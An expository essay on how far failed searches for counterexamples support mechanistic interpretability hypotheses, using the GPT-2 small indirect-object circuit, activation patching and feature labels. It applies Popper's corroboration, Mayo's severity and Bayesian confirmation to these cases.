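# Whether failed searches for counterexamples confirm a mechanistic hypothesis

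## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims and what would refute it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs and what each part computes. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a particular network produce a particular behaviour, and how. For example, a hypothesis might be that a few components of a language model find a name earlier in a sentence and copy it to the end. Researchers test such a hypothesis by looking for counterexamples, which are inputs, or interventions on the network's internals, for which the hypothesis predicts the wrong result.

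AI agents now do some of this searching. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes explanations, tests them on prompts it writes, and revises them. It can stop early once the leading explanation has settled and no new counterexamples turn up. Suppose an agent spends a day trying to refute an explanation by running thousands of sentences through the network and altering the network's parts, and it finds no counterexamples. How much we learn about the network from this depends on what the explanation ruled out, because an explanation that ruled out very little would have survived whether or not it was true.

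### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logits determine each token's probability. At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head "attends" to that position and earlier ones by giving them different weights, then copies information from them in transformed form. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

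A circuit is a subset of these components that, according to the hypothesis, carries out a given task. Later researchers have often revisited the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

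The proposed algorithm finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assign the work to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads operate at the second "John", attend to the first and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) operate at the last position, read that information and reduce the name mover heads' attention to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the duplicate signal by another route. Negative name mover heads reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name mover heads take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular ones.

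### Activation patching, resample ablation and features

Most tests of such an account rely on activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one input (its activation) with its output on another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), an experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and runs it again with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the substituted activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

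The direction of the swap affects what a patching experiment can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it denoising when the experimenter copies an activation from a clean prompt, where the behaviour occurs, into a run on a corrupted prompt, where it does not. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, called noising or resample ablation, copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. If a component C needs signals from both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, while corrupting A alone leaves the output intact because B still provides a signal. *PatchLens* is therefore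 wrong to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information lay elsewhere, since A can contribute to the behaviour even when patching it has no effect.

Wang and colleagues knocked out components with a relative of resample ablation, replacing a component's activation with its average over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They found that setting the activation to zero gave noisy results. Zero is also an arbitrary value that later components may never receive in normal operation.

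Some hypotheses concern features instead of whole components. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that is hypothesized to represent one concept. Researchers often extract candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each activation using a few active units out of many. They then label a unit by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and problems tend to start at this step.

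### The claims inside the hypothesis, and a counterexample to each

The IOI explanation combines several claims that can be true or false separately. The simplest claim about behaviour is that GPT-2 small completes these sentences with the indirect object. A single input and the model's output can refute it, but which outputs count as refutations depends on how the claim is worded. Across 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, yet gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%, presumably because of stricter scoring or different sentences. If the indirect object is "Mary" and the model ranks "the" above "Mary" and "Mary" above "John", the result refutes the claim that the model always ranks the indirect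 object first, but fits the claim that it ranks the indirect object above the subject.

A claim about what a part computes needs a different sort of counterexample, because a network can reach the right output by steps other than those in the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. Only intervening on the network or inspecting its activations can refute the claim about steps. Wang and colleagues ran a good test of their hypothesis that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John" and not the name itself. When they patched in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference (the score of "Mary"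 minus the score of "John") fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When they patched in outputs from sentences with a different subject in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that amount. If the heads carried the name, the second patch should have had the larger effect. Wang and colleagues also list checks that they skipped for lack of time, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads really copy positional information, so nobody had yet tested the hypothesis on those points.

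For a feature, the natural counterexample is a matched negative, a text that resembles the ones on which the feature fires but lacks the concept named in the feature's label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes 12 prompts on which the feature should fire and 12 matched negatives for each hypothesis. One feature in their study was first given a label about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, which was later revised to informal French phrasing in such contexts. Only the first label predicts that the feature will fire on ordinary English troubleshooting advice, so a single paragraph of such advice can tell the two apart.

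Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text represent reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these candidate features became active when a few associated tokens were inserted into text that contained no reasoning. A feature that seems to represent reflection may only detect the word "wait". For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature, and paraphrases that preserved the reasoning but suppressed the feature. The paraphrases are also counterexamples, since a feature for reasoning should stay active when only the wording changes.

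The IOI hypothesis also implies that no attention head outside the circuit matters. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) is the average when every head outside the circuit C is knocked out. Wang and colleagues measured F(M) at 3.56 and the gap |F(M) − F(C)| at 0.46, so the circuit alone reaches 87% of the model's performance. But this comparison would miss a backup mechanism outside the circuit. Their completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, and requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of C. If the removal lowers the circuit's logit difference much more than the full model's, something outside the circuit contributes to the task.

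Wang and colleagues discovered such helpers when they knocked out all the name mover heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They added these backup heads to the circuit. The enlarged circuit then did well against ten random choices of K and against the removal of whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. An investigator who had tried only the random sets and the whole classes would have reported no counterexample to a false claim. Trying every set was not feasible, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

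The claim about outside components covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and they found that knocking out every MLP after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. This finding would refute the looser claim that 26 heads perform the task by themselves, but it does not refute their hypothesis.

Finally, a mechanistic hypothesis covers a certain range of inputs. Wang and colleagues tested their account on sentences from 15 templates. They also constructed sentences that don't fit those templates, on which the model errs much more often. Such a sentence counts against the hypothesis only if the hypothesis covered it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, and that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The table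 adapts their examples for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | One name, with the grammar fixed | Where the model represents the value of that name |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and so its position | The value and position of the indirect object |
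| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object, which stays in second place | Its value but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, with no repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

A searcher who used only the third row would never catch a mistake about how the heads handle position. To confirm a whole circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. This is feasible for sentences from a template but much harder for an agent on live web pages, where, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), no two trials are comparable in the way patching requires. When the experimenters in that study tried to create a matched failure by removing the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent hallucinated an action in only 38% of cases.

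A narrow range of inputs can also make rival hypotheses indistinguishable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors and a neuron that responds to men behave identically on such data. An agent could search the data at length without refuting either label, but a single sentence about a male nurse might show which label is wrong.

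### Universal and approximate claims

The number of counterexamples needed to refute a hypothesis depends on its logical form. Let h(x) be the predicted result of a test x, and m(x) the measured result. A universal hypothesis states that |m(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε for every x in some set, where ε is the tolerance. A single x in the set for which the difference exceeds ε refutes it. An approximate hypothesis states that |m(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ when x is drawn from a distribution D. If δ is 1%, the hypothesis allows the difference to exceed ε in one case in a hundred.

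In the GPT-2 small example, the model ranked the indirect object first in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The roughly 700 exceptions refute the claim that it always does so, but not the claim that it does so 99% of the time. Refuting the 99% claim requires estimating the failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 sentences will contain at least one failure about 63% of the time, so a single failure is unsurprising. Ten failures would be strong evidence against the claim, because their probability would be below one in a million.

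This arithmetic assumes random sampling, but an agent hunting for counterexamples looks where it expects the hypothesis to fail. Ten failures found this way may all lie within the 1% of cases that the hypothesis allows as exceptions, so they do not show how common failure is. They can refute a universal hypothesis without refuting the approximate version.

Many results are weaker still, because they concern averages. The 87% figure for the IOI circuit compares the circuit's mean logit difference with the model's. A circuit whose logit difference was too large on half the sentences and too small on the other half could score just as well. A single sentence on which circuit and model disagree sharply therefore doesn't refute the figure, though it does count against the stronger claim that the circuit matches the model sentence by sentence.

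The choice between the two forms also affects how to read the results of Ma and colleagues. They acknowledge that their definition of a genuine reasoning feature is strict. The feature must not fire on non-reasoning text merely because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it must stay stable under paraphrase. No feature in their study met these criteria. This result does not refute the claim that a feature fires more on reasoning than on other text, but someone who claimed only that would have claimed very little about reasoning.

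The tolerance ε needs to be set in advance for the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and extend it to include the metric that defines precision. A proponent who hasn't stated both ε and the metric can reclassify any discrepancy as noise after seeing it.

### Why vague hypotheses survive

Calls for interpretability research to make refutable claims predate most work on circuits in language models. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. One of its cases is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods produced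 nearly the same map after all the network's parameters were reinitialised. The maps looked right to people because they picked out edges, and they would have looked right for almost any network, so testing more photographs would not have revealed the problem.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to fix a vague hypothesis by strengthening one example in steps. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN means deep neural network), which no experiment can contradict because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The next version, that such neurons should exist if selectivity matters, is testable but weak, because they might exist even if selectivity doesn't matter. A better version predicts that disabling these neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that disabling curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects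 in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and compares this with a rival hypothesis that directions spread across many neurons matter more.

The same exercise works on the IOI circuit. Suppose someone claims only that the name mover heads "play a key role" in the task, and an agent disables all of them and finds that performance drops by 5%. The proponent can answer that the role is key but other heads can fill it, and the wording of the claim allows that answer. If the claim were instead that disabling those heads will remove at least half of the logit difference, the same experiment would refute it. A day without counterexamples is little evidence for the vague claim, because no result the agent could have obtained would have counted as one.

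Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as a valid mechanistic one only if it is falsifiable, concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to real entities inside the network, and traces a continuous causal chain. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines falsifiability as making a clear set of testable predictions. It also introduces a measure of degree called precision, which is the expected log-probability that an explanation assigns to the data if the explanation is true. Precision is high when the predictions concentrate on a few possible outcomes. For example, "this patch will cut the logit difference by 80% to 90%" is more precise than "this patch will change the logit difference", which excludes almost nothing.

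Current work meets the standard unevenly. Lee and colleagues judge that causal and mechanistic studies offer weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses more often than the methods Leavitt and Morcos criticised do. They also find that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, respond inconsistently to the same intervention on similar inputs, or influence a behaviour only as well as other features do, which makes it hard to agree on what would count as a failed prediction. Even a testable hypothesis may be the wrong one of several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published apparently valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms.

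## When surviving a test counts as support: Popper, Mayo and Bayes

A hypothesis that is precise enough to fail can still survive a search because the searcher looked in the wrong places. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a hypothesis gains by surviving a test. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) held that survival gives a hypothesis a good record without making it probable. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, Mayo (2006) starts from the principle that data support a claim only if they come from a severe test, one that would very probably have revealed any error in the claim. Bayesians assign the hypothesis a probability and raise it whenever survival is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

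One failed search is enough to compare Popper, Mayo and Bayes. Suppose an agent looks for counterexamples to the hypothesis H that a certain group of attention heads copies names, and finds none. Suppose also that H had a probability of 0.3 before the search, and that the agent never reports a counterexample to a true hypothesis, so the false-alarm rate α is zero. The search power π, which is the probability that the search reports a counterexample if H is false, is 0.9 for a good search and 0.1 for a poor one.

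### Popper's corroboration

Popper starts from a logical asymmetry between observations and universal statements. A single observation can contradict a universal statement, but no number of them can entail one. Even if the heads copy the name in a million sentences, nothing follows about the next one. Favourable cases are also easy to find. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler and saw those theories confirmed by whatever happened. Support for a claim that some heads "play a key role" is easy to find in the same way.

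Refutation is harder in practice than the logic suggests. Popper required a reproducible effect, since he did not think a stray observation was enough to overturn a theory. He defined such an effect as one that anyone can regularly reproduce by carrying out the experiment as prescribed, although Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, complain that he never spelled out what counts as one. An agent that reports a counterexample would meet Popper's standard by providing the input and the intervention so that others can rerun them.

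In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of her book on statistical inference, Mayo argues that claims about mechanisms can rarely be refuted by logic alone, because a test of them relies on many further assumptions (the Duhem problem, discussed below). Her example is kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea through funeral cannibalism. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. Stanley Prusiner's preparations from related diseases seemed to contain only protein, and at first he thought he had made a mistake. But the result kept recurring, and experimenters eventually showed that the protein could transmit disease. It was still logically possible that some nucleic acid was involved, but defending the old rule had become bad science.

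A theory that stands up to such attempts is "corroborated", in Popper's term. He says that the absence of a refutation is not enough, since anyone can construct any number of theories that fit the accepted observations. Counting favourable cases does not help either. People have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge of the electron, yet Popper judged Robert Millikan's value for that charge to be better corroborated than "all crows are black". Millikan's value was precise, so almost any other measurement would have refuted it.

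Popper's other remarks on degrees of corroboration carry over easily to circuits. He held that the first few favourable results count for more than later ones of the same kind, but that a result in a new field of application can raise the degree considerably. An agent that has tried a thousand sentences from one template therefore gains little corroboration from the next thousand, but might gain a lot from ten sentences of a different type. The precision of a prediction also matters. Popper gave palmists no credit for correct predictions because these were so cautious that they would probably have come true anyway.

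Corroboration is also a report, as of a given time, on how severe a theory's tests have been and how the theory fared in them. New results can turn a good report into a bad one, but Popper held that a theory refuted by a reproducible experiment cannot later receive a good report.

Popper denied that this standing is a probability. The claim "these heads copy the name after attending to its position" entails "these heads affect the output", so no evidence can make the first claim more probable than the second. If researchers wanted probable hypotheses, they would choose the vaguer claim, or better still a tautology. Popper concluded that because researchers want informative hypotheses, they want something other than high probability. His argument shows that probability cannot be the only aim of research, but not that it is useless for deciding whether to rely on an informative claim once they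 have one.

### Popper's measures of severity

Popper did use probabilities to measure how much a result says in favour of a hypothesis. Write P(e | h) for the probability of a result e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e) for its probability on background knowledge alone. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he measured what he called the explanatory power of h by

E(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) + P(e)].

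E is close to 1 when the hypothesis makes the result nearly certain and the result was otherwise improbable. It is zero when the hypothesis makes no difference to the result's probability. Popper's measure of a test's severity, presented in 1963, uses the same comparison (Poletiek, 2009, *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*). In its simplest form, severity is the ratio P(e | h)/P(e).

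For a failed search, e is silence. With no false alarms, P(silence | H) = 1. Silence can come about in two ways: H is true, or H is false and the search misses the fault. So

P(silence) = P(H) + (1 − P(H))(1 − π) = 1 − (1 − P(H))π,

and the severity ratio is 1/(1 − (1 − P(H))π). With P(H) = 0.3 it is 2.7 for the good search and 1.08 for the poor one. A value of 1 would mean that silence was bound to occur anyway. Popper rarely discussed anything like search power, but his own formula depends on it.

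Popper's favourite illustration is a coin. The hypothesis is that it lands heads half the time, and the result is that the observed share of heads falls within δ of one half. The hypothesis gives this result a probability of 0.993 both for a million tosses with δ = 0.00135 and for a hundred tosses with δ = 0.135. Without the hypothesis, its probability is about 2δ, which is 0.0027 for the million tosses and 0.27 for the hundred. E is therefore 0.995 for the large sample and about 0.57 for the small one. (Popper printed 0.76 for the small sample, apparently because he used δ where his formula has 2δ.) Likewise, a circuit that matches the model only within a wide tolerance gets less support from the match than one that matches it closely.

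For a universal law that has passed n severe tests, E is n/(n + 2), or 0.83 after ten tests and 0.98 after a hundred. Popper called the method crude for theories that are not statistical. The formula does not suit an agent's thousand sentences, because it assumes that each test could easily have had the opposite result.

The severity ratio has a defect that matters for mechanistic hypotheses, which usually bundle several claims together. Suppose someone adds to H a claim A that the search never touched, such as that another set of heads hedges against confident mistakes. The longer hypothesis "H and A" also makes silence certain, so it gets the same ratio of 2.7 and the same E. Popper thought it wrong to call an untested addition as well confirmed as the part that the test had examined, and he therefore defined degree of corroboration separately:

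C(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) − P(h and e) + P(e)].

After the good search, C is 0.59 for H. If A is independent of H and has a probability of 0.5, C for "H and A" drops to 0.52. This correction is in the right direction, but 0.52 is still too high when nobody has examined A. Popper added that no such number measures corroboration unless e reports sincere attempts at refutation. He thought no formula could capture this condition, which a later section discusses.

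### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo keeps Popper's demand for serious attempts at refutation. She blames the lack of progress among his followers, the critical rationalists, on their failure to show why anyone should accept that only severe tests provide evidence. Her own defence relies on the properties of testing methods. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, she assigns probability to the method rather than the hypothesis. She treats a method's capability to uncover mistaken claims as a property as real as a microscope's resolution.

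In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo describes a drug company whose randomized trial has given disappointing results. The chief executive orders the analysts to keep dividing the data until they find something positive. If they find a subgroup of patients who improved, this agrees with the claim that the drug works, but it is poor evidence for the claim because they would very probably have found some such subgroup even if the drug did nothing. Mayo quotes with approval a similar rule from the committees that investigated the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel for inventing data: a study must give facts that might refute its hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that support it.

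van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, set out her requirement in two parts. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and it must be highly probable that the hypothesis would not have passed the test so well if it were false. They then go through her example of a water plant with a leaking cooling system. The discharged water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem. Inspectors take 100 measurements, whose average has a standard error of one degree, and get 152.

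The claim that the true mean is above 150 has passed a severe test, because if the mean were only 150, the average would have come out below the observed 152 more than 97% of the time. The stronger claim that the true mean is above 153 has not been tested severely. If the mean were exactly 153, the average would have been 152 or lower only 16% of the time and would usually have been higher, so the data provide hardly any support for an emergency. The measurements and the test are the same for both claims, which is why Mayo says that a claim has passed severely or not, and never that a data set is severe in itself.

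Suppose an agent tests a hypothesis on 300 random sentences from one template and finds no failures. If the hypothesis failed on 1% of such sentences, the agent would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, so the claim that the failure rate is below 1% has passed a severe test. The claim that the rate is below 0.1% has passed a much weaker test, because at that rate the chance of finding a failure would have been only 26%. If errors on other templates leave no trace on this one, the search doesn't test whether the hypothesis holds on those templates, because the agent would have seen the same results either way.

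The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's book of that name, gives a formula for severity. Let d(e, H) be the discrepancy between result and hypothesis. Severity is the probability that, if H were false, the test would have given a larger discrepancy than the one observed. When a search can only find a counterexample or find none, finding none gives the smaller discrepancy. H then passes with severity π, which is 0.9 for the good search and 0.1 for the poor one.

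When a search records degrees of misfit, severity can vary while power stays the same. Suppose an agent reports a counterexample only when circuit and model differ by more than 0.5 in logit difference. It will report none whether the worst gap it finds is 0.45 or 0.1. The search has the same power in both cases, because power depends only on the cutoff. Severity is higher when the worst gap is 0.1, because a false hypothesis would less often yield a worst gap that small. An agent that reports only "no counterexample found" omits the worst gap, which readers need to judge severity.

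More data does not always settle how severely a claim has been tested. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* proves that severity fails to converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for accepting a claim also changes with the sample size. In the water example, if the true mean were exactly 150, the severity of the claim that it is above 150 would keep varying between 0 and 1 however many measurements the inspectors took. The problem is narrow, but it is a reason not to use a single pass mark, such as 0.95, for searches of every length.

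### The Bayesian account, and Sober on absence of evidence

For a Bayesian, silence (the search reporting no counterexample) confirms H whenever P(silence | H) is greater than P(silence | not-H). The first probability is 1 − α and the second is 1 − π, so silence confirms H when π exceeds α, meaning that the search is more likely to report a counterexample if H is false than if H is true. Silence from any search that does better than chance therefore provides some confirmation, and the dispute is over how much it provides.

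By Bayes' theorem, P(H | silence)/P(H) equals P(silence | H)/P(silence), which is Popper's severity ratio. Popper used this ratio to measure how hard the test was, and for a Bayesian it is the factor by which the probability of H increases. The good search raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.81, and the poor one raises it to 0.32.

| Measure for a silent search (prior 0.3, no false alarms) | π = 0.9 | π = 0.1 |
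|---|---|---|
| Popper's severity ratio | 2.70 | 1.08 |
| Popper's explanatory power, E | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Popper's degree of corroboration, C | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Mayo's severity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bayes factor | 10 | 1.11 |
| Probability of H after the search | 0.81 | 0.32 |

The good search scores well above the poor one on every measure. But none of the measures is useful to a proponent of H who knows nothing about π.

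Elliott Sober's 2009 work on absence of evidence explains why the right-hand column is so close to nothing. In one of his examples, intermediate forms between two species must have existed if the species share an ancestor, and existed with a probability of one half if they don't. Suppose palaeontologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of any form that existed. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.99 on common ancestry and 0.995 on separate ancestry. Finding no fossil is therefore evidence for separate ancestry, contrary to the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.005. Finding a fossil would have favoured common ancestry by two to one.

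Another of his cases, a fishing net, comes from the physicist Arthur Eddington. If the holes in the net let every small fish through, the catch will contain only large fish whether or not the lake has small ones, so it is no evidence either way. An agent whose prompts all come from one template has the same problem if the hypothesis fails only on other templates. Its search has zero power to detect those failures, so finding none has a Bayes factor of 1, however many more prompts it tries from that template.

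Many Bayesians nevertheless reject severity as a separate consideration, because they hold that all the evidence in an experiment lies in the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis. Other results the test could have produced don't matter. This dispute has little practical effect for a search that either finds a counterexample or finds none, because the chance of finding one under not-H already fixes the chance of finding none. Van Dongen and colleagues defend a middle position, in which severity matters when planning a test. They call a test severe if an investigator can expect strong evidence from it, whichever way it comes out, and they measure this by the average size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the same prior as before, this average is about 5.3 bits for the good search and 0.4 bits for the poor one, so an investigator choosing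 between them in advance should choose the good one.

### Does survival justify relying on H in new cases?

An engineer might plan to stop a model from repeating patients' names by disabling the heads that H identifies. The engineer needs to know what will happen on prompts nobody has tried. If corroboration is only a report on past tests, it is hard to see how it can help the engineer predict this.

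People prefer to base predictions on well-tested scientific theories. Wesley Salmon objected in 1981 that Popper could give no reason for this preference, since Popper had denied that a good record makes future success any more likely. Popper answered that acting on the best-tested theory is rational because no better policy is available, although nobody can have good reasons to expect the policy to succeed. Salmon thought this conceded the point. If past results are no evidence about new cases, an untested theory is as good a guide to them as one that has passed every test.

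Consider a rival hypothesis, H*, on which the heads copy names on every input tested so far and do something else on all the others. H* fits every result that H fits, and makes it equally certain that the search would find no counterexample. Popper would reject H* as ad hoc, and he proposed methodological rules against such hypotheses. But he described these rules as conventions, like the rules of chess, and a convention gives the engineer no reason to think that H* is false. I see no answer to Salmon's objection in Popper's own terms.

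Mayo's account and the Bayesian one do better, but both need an assumption that connects the tested inputs with new ones. On Mayo's account, H has not passed a severe test against H*, because the search could not have exposed the failures that H* describes. The engineer must either restrict H to the kinds of prompts the search sampled or argue that H* could not be true of a network. For a Bayesian, finding no counterexamples leaves the odds between H and H* unchanged, so the preference for H has to come from the prior.

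That prior is easy to defend for H*. A trained network with fixed weights has no record of which prompts an experimenter has used, so it cannot treat a prompt differently because it has been tested. It will also respond to the same prompt tomorrow much as it does today. Popper's worry about whether the future will resemble the past is therefore minor here. The serious worry is whether the new prompts resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter to the mechanism.

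### Base rates and Howson's objection

Colin Howson objected in the 1990s that relying on Mayo's severity measure commits the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a claim by a test result while ignoring how often such claims are true. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the claim that this person is ill has passed with a severity of 0.95, because a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. Yet only about 2% of the people who test positive are ill.

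Mayo replied with the example of a student who does well on demanding tests of readiness for college. If he comes from a town where hardly anyone is ready, the Bayesian calculation can give a low probability that he is ready despite his good scores, while the same scores would count in favour of a student from another town. Mayo thinks this gets the evidence wrong, because the scores are about the student and the frequency of readiness is a fact about his town. She distinguishes claims that tests have probed well from claims that are probable, and says that science needs the former.

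Howson and Mayo are both partly right, and whose argument matters more depends on where the hypothesis came from. Suppose an agent writes labels for 1,000 features, only ten of the labels are correct, and a search with a power of 0.95 tries to refute each one. All ten correct labels survive, and so do about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Every survivor has passed with a severity of 0.95, but only one in six is correct. Anyone who plans to use the surviving labels needs Howson's calculation, and an experimenter could measure the base rate it requires. A researcher who has worked out a single circuit over several months has no such population of hypotheses. Mayo's reply is stronger in that case, because any base rate would depend on an arbitrary choice of which other hypotheses to count.

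### Can anyone justify a prior over mechanisms?

Popper argued that logic alone cannot supply prior probabilities. Suppose we give equal probabilities to equal intervals of a quantity such as length. If a better theory later corrects the scale of measurement unevenly, the intervals are no longer equal and the probabilities have to change too, which shows that they depended on empirical knowledge.

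Circuits raise the same problem. If every subset of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is equally likely to be the circuit, the chance that the true circuit has 26 heads or fewer is below one in a trillion, since nearly all subsets contain around 72 heads. If instead every size from 0 to 144 is equally likely, the chance is 19%. Neither assignment looks more neutral. A researcher could argue for small circuits from what training tends to produce or from earlier results, but that argument would be empirical rather than logical.

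Popper argued that a universal law has a logical probability of zero in an infinite universe. Setting P(H) = 0 in the severity ratio above gives 1/(1 − π), which is also the Bayes factor when there are no false alarms. The result contains no prior to choose, but *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that his measure cannot be applied at all if universal statements have zero probability on any evidence we might have. In any case, a hypothesis about one network over a stated range of inputs is a more limited claim than a law of nature, so there is little reason to give it a probability of zero.

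A common approach is to report only the Bayes factor and let readers supply their own prior for H, but π still depends on a prior over the ways H could be false. The search may expose some of these better than others. Suppose H has two rivals. If other heads do the copying, the search finds a counterexample with a probability of 0.95. If the heads in H copy names only in short sentences, it finds one with a probability of 0.05. When the rivals are equally probable, π is 0.5 and finding no counterexample has a Bayes factor of 2. When the rival about short sentences is nine times as probable as the other, π is 0.14 and the same result from the same search has a Bayes factor of 1.16.

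van Dongen and colleagues make a related complaint about Mayo, that her principle doesn't say which alternatives a test must be able to detect. They imagine testing the claim that 90% of swans are white. One swan is enough if the alternative is that all swans are black, but if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white, it takes a large sample. The criticism is fair to the short statement of her principle, though her calculation for the water plant does name the alternative, a mean of exactly 153 degrees. Sober too preferred to compare specific hypotheses with one another, because the bare denial of a hypothesis seldom gives a result any definite probability. For a failed search the sensible course is to report a separate power for each rival: 0.95 against the claim that other heads do the work, and 0.05 against the claim about short sentences. Readers who have priors over the rivals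 can then average the figures, and those who reject such priors can still see that the search hardly examined long sentences.

### Severe tests in interpretability

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, brought severe testing to the study of neural networks. They ask researchers to consider, before interpreting their results, how likely their method is to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent, if it is. This probability is the power of the search.

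Vilas and colleagues use factual recall as their running example, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One hypothesis is that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about France at the position of the word "France", using weights that work like a memory of paired keys and values. Each key detects a pattern in the input, and its value supplies the associated information. Vilas and colleagues derive the predictions that some vectors in an MLP's first weight matrix should respond strongly to a subject such as France, and that the matching vectors in its second matrix should promote attributes of that subject.

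They add that such predictions should differ from what one would expect of an untrained network, and that researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations. A test that an untrained network would also pass is not a severe test of a claim about what the trained network has learned. A similar comparison revealed the problem with the saliency maps described earlier.

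Vilas and colleagues also criticise studies that find a component with a causal effect on the output and treat that finding as an explanation. They cite work on factual recall in which locating a fact in the middle MLP layers did not mean that changing those layers would edit the fact effectively. Mayo's water plant example helps explain how this can happen. A patching experiment may severely test the claim that certain layers matter but barely test a stronger claim about what those layers do, which is the claim the editing experiment tested.

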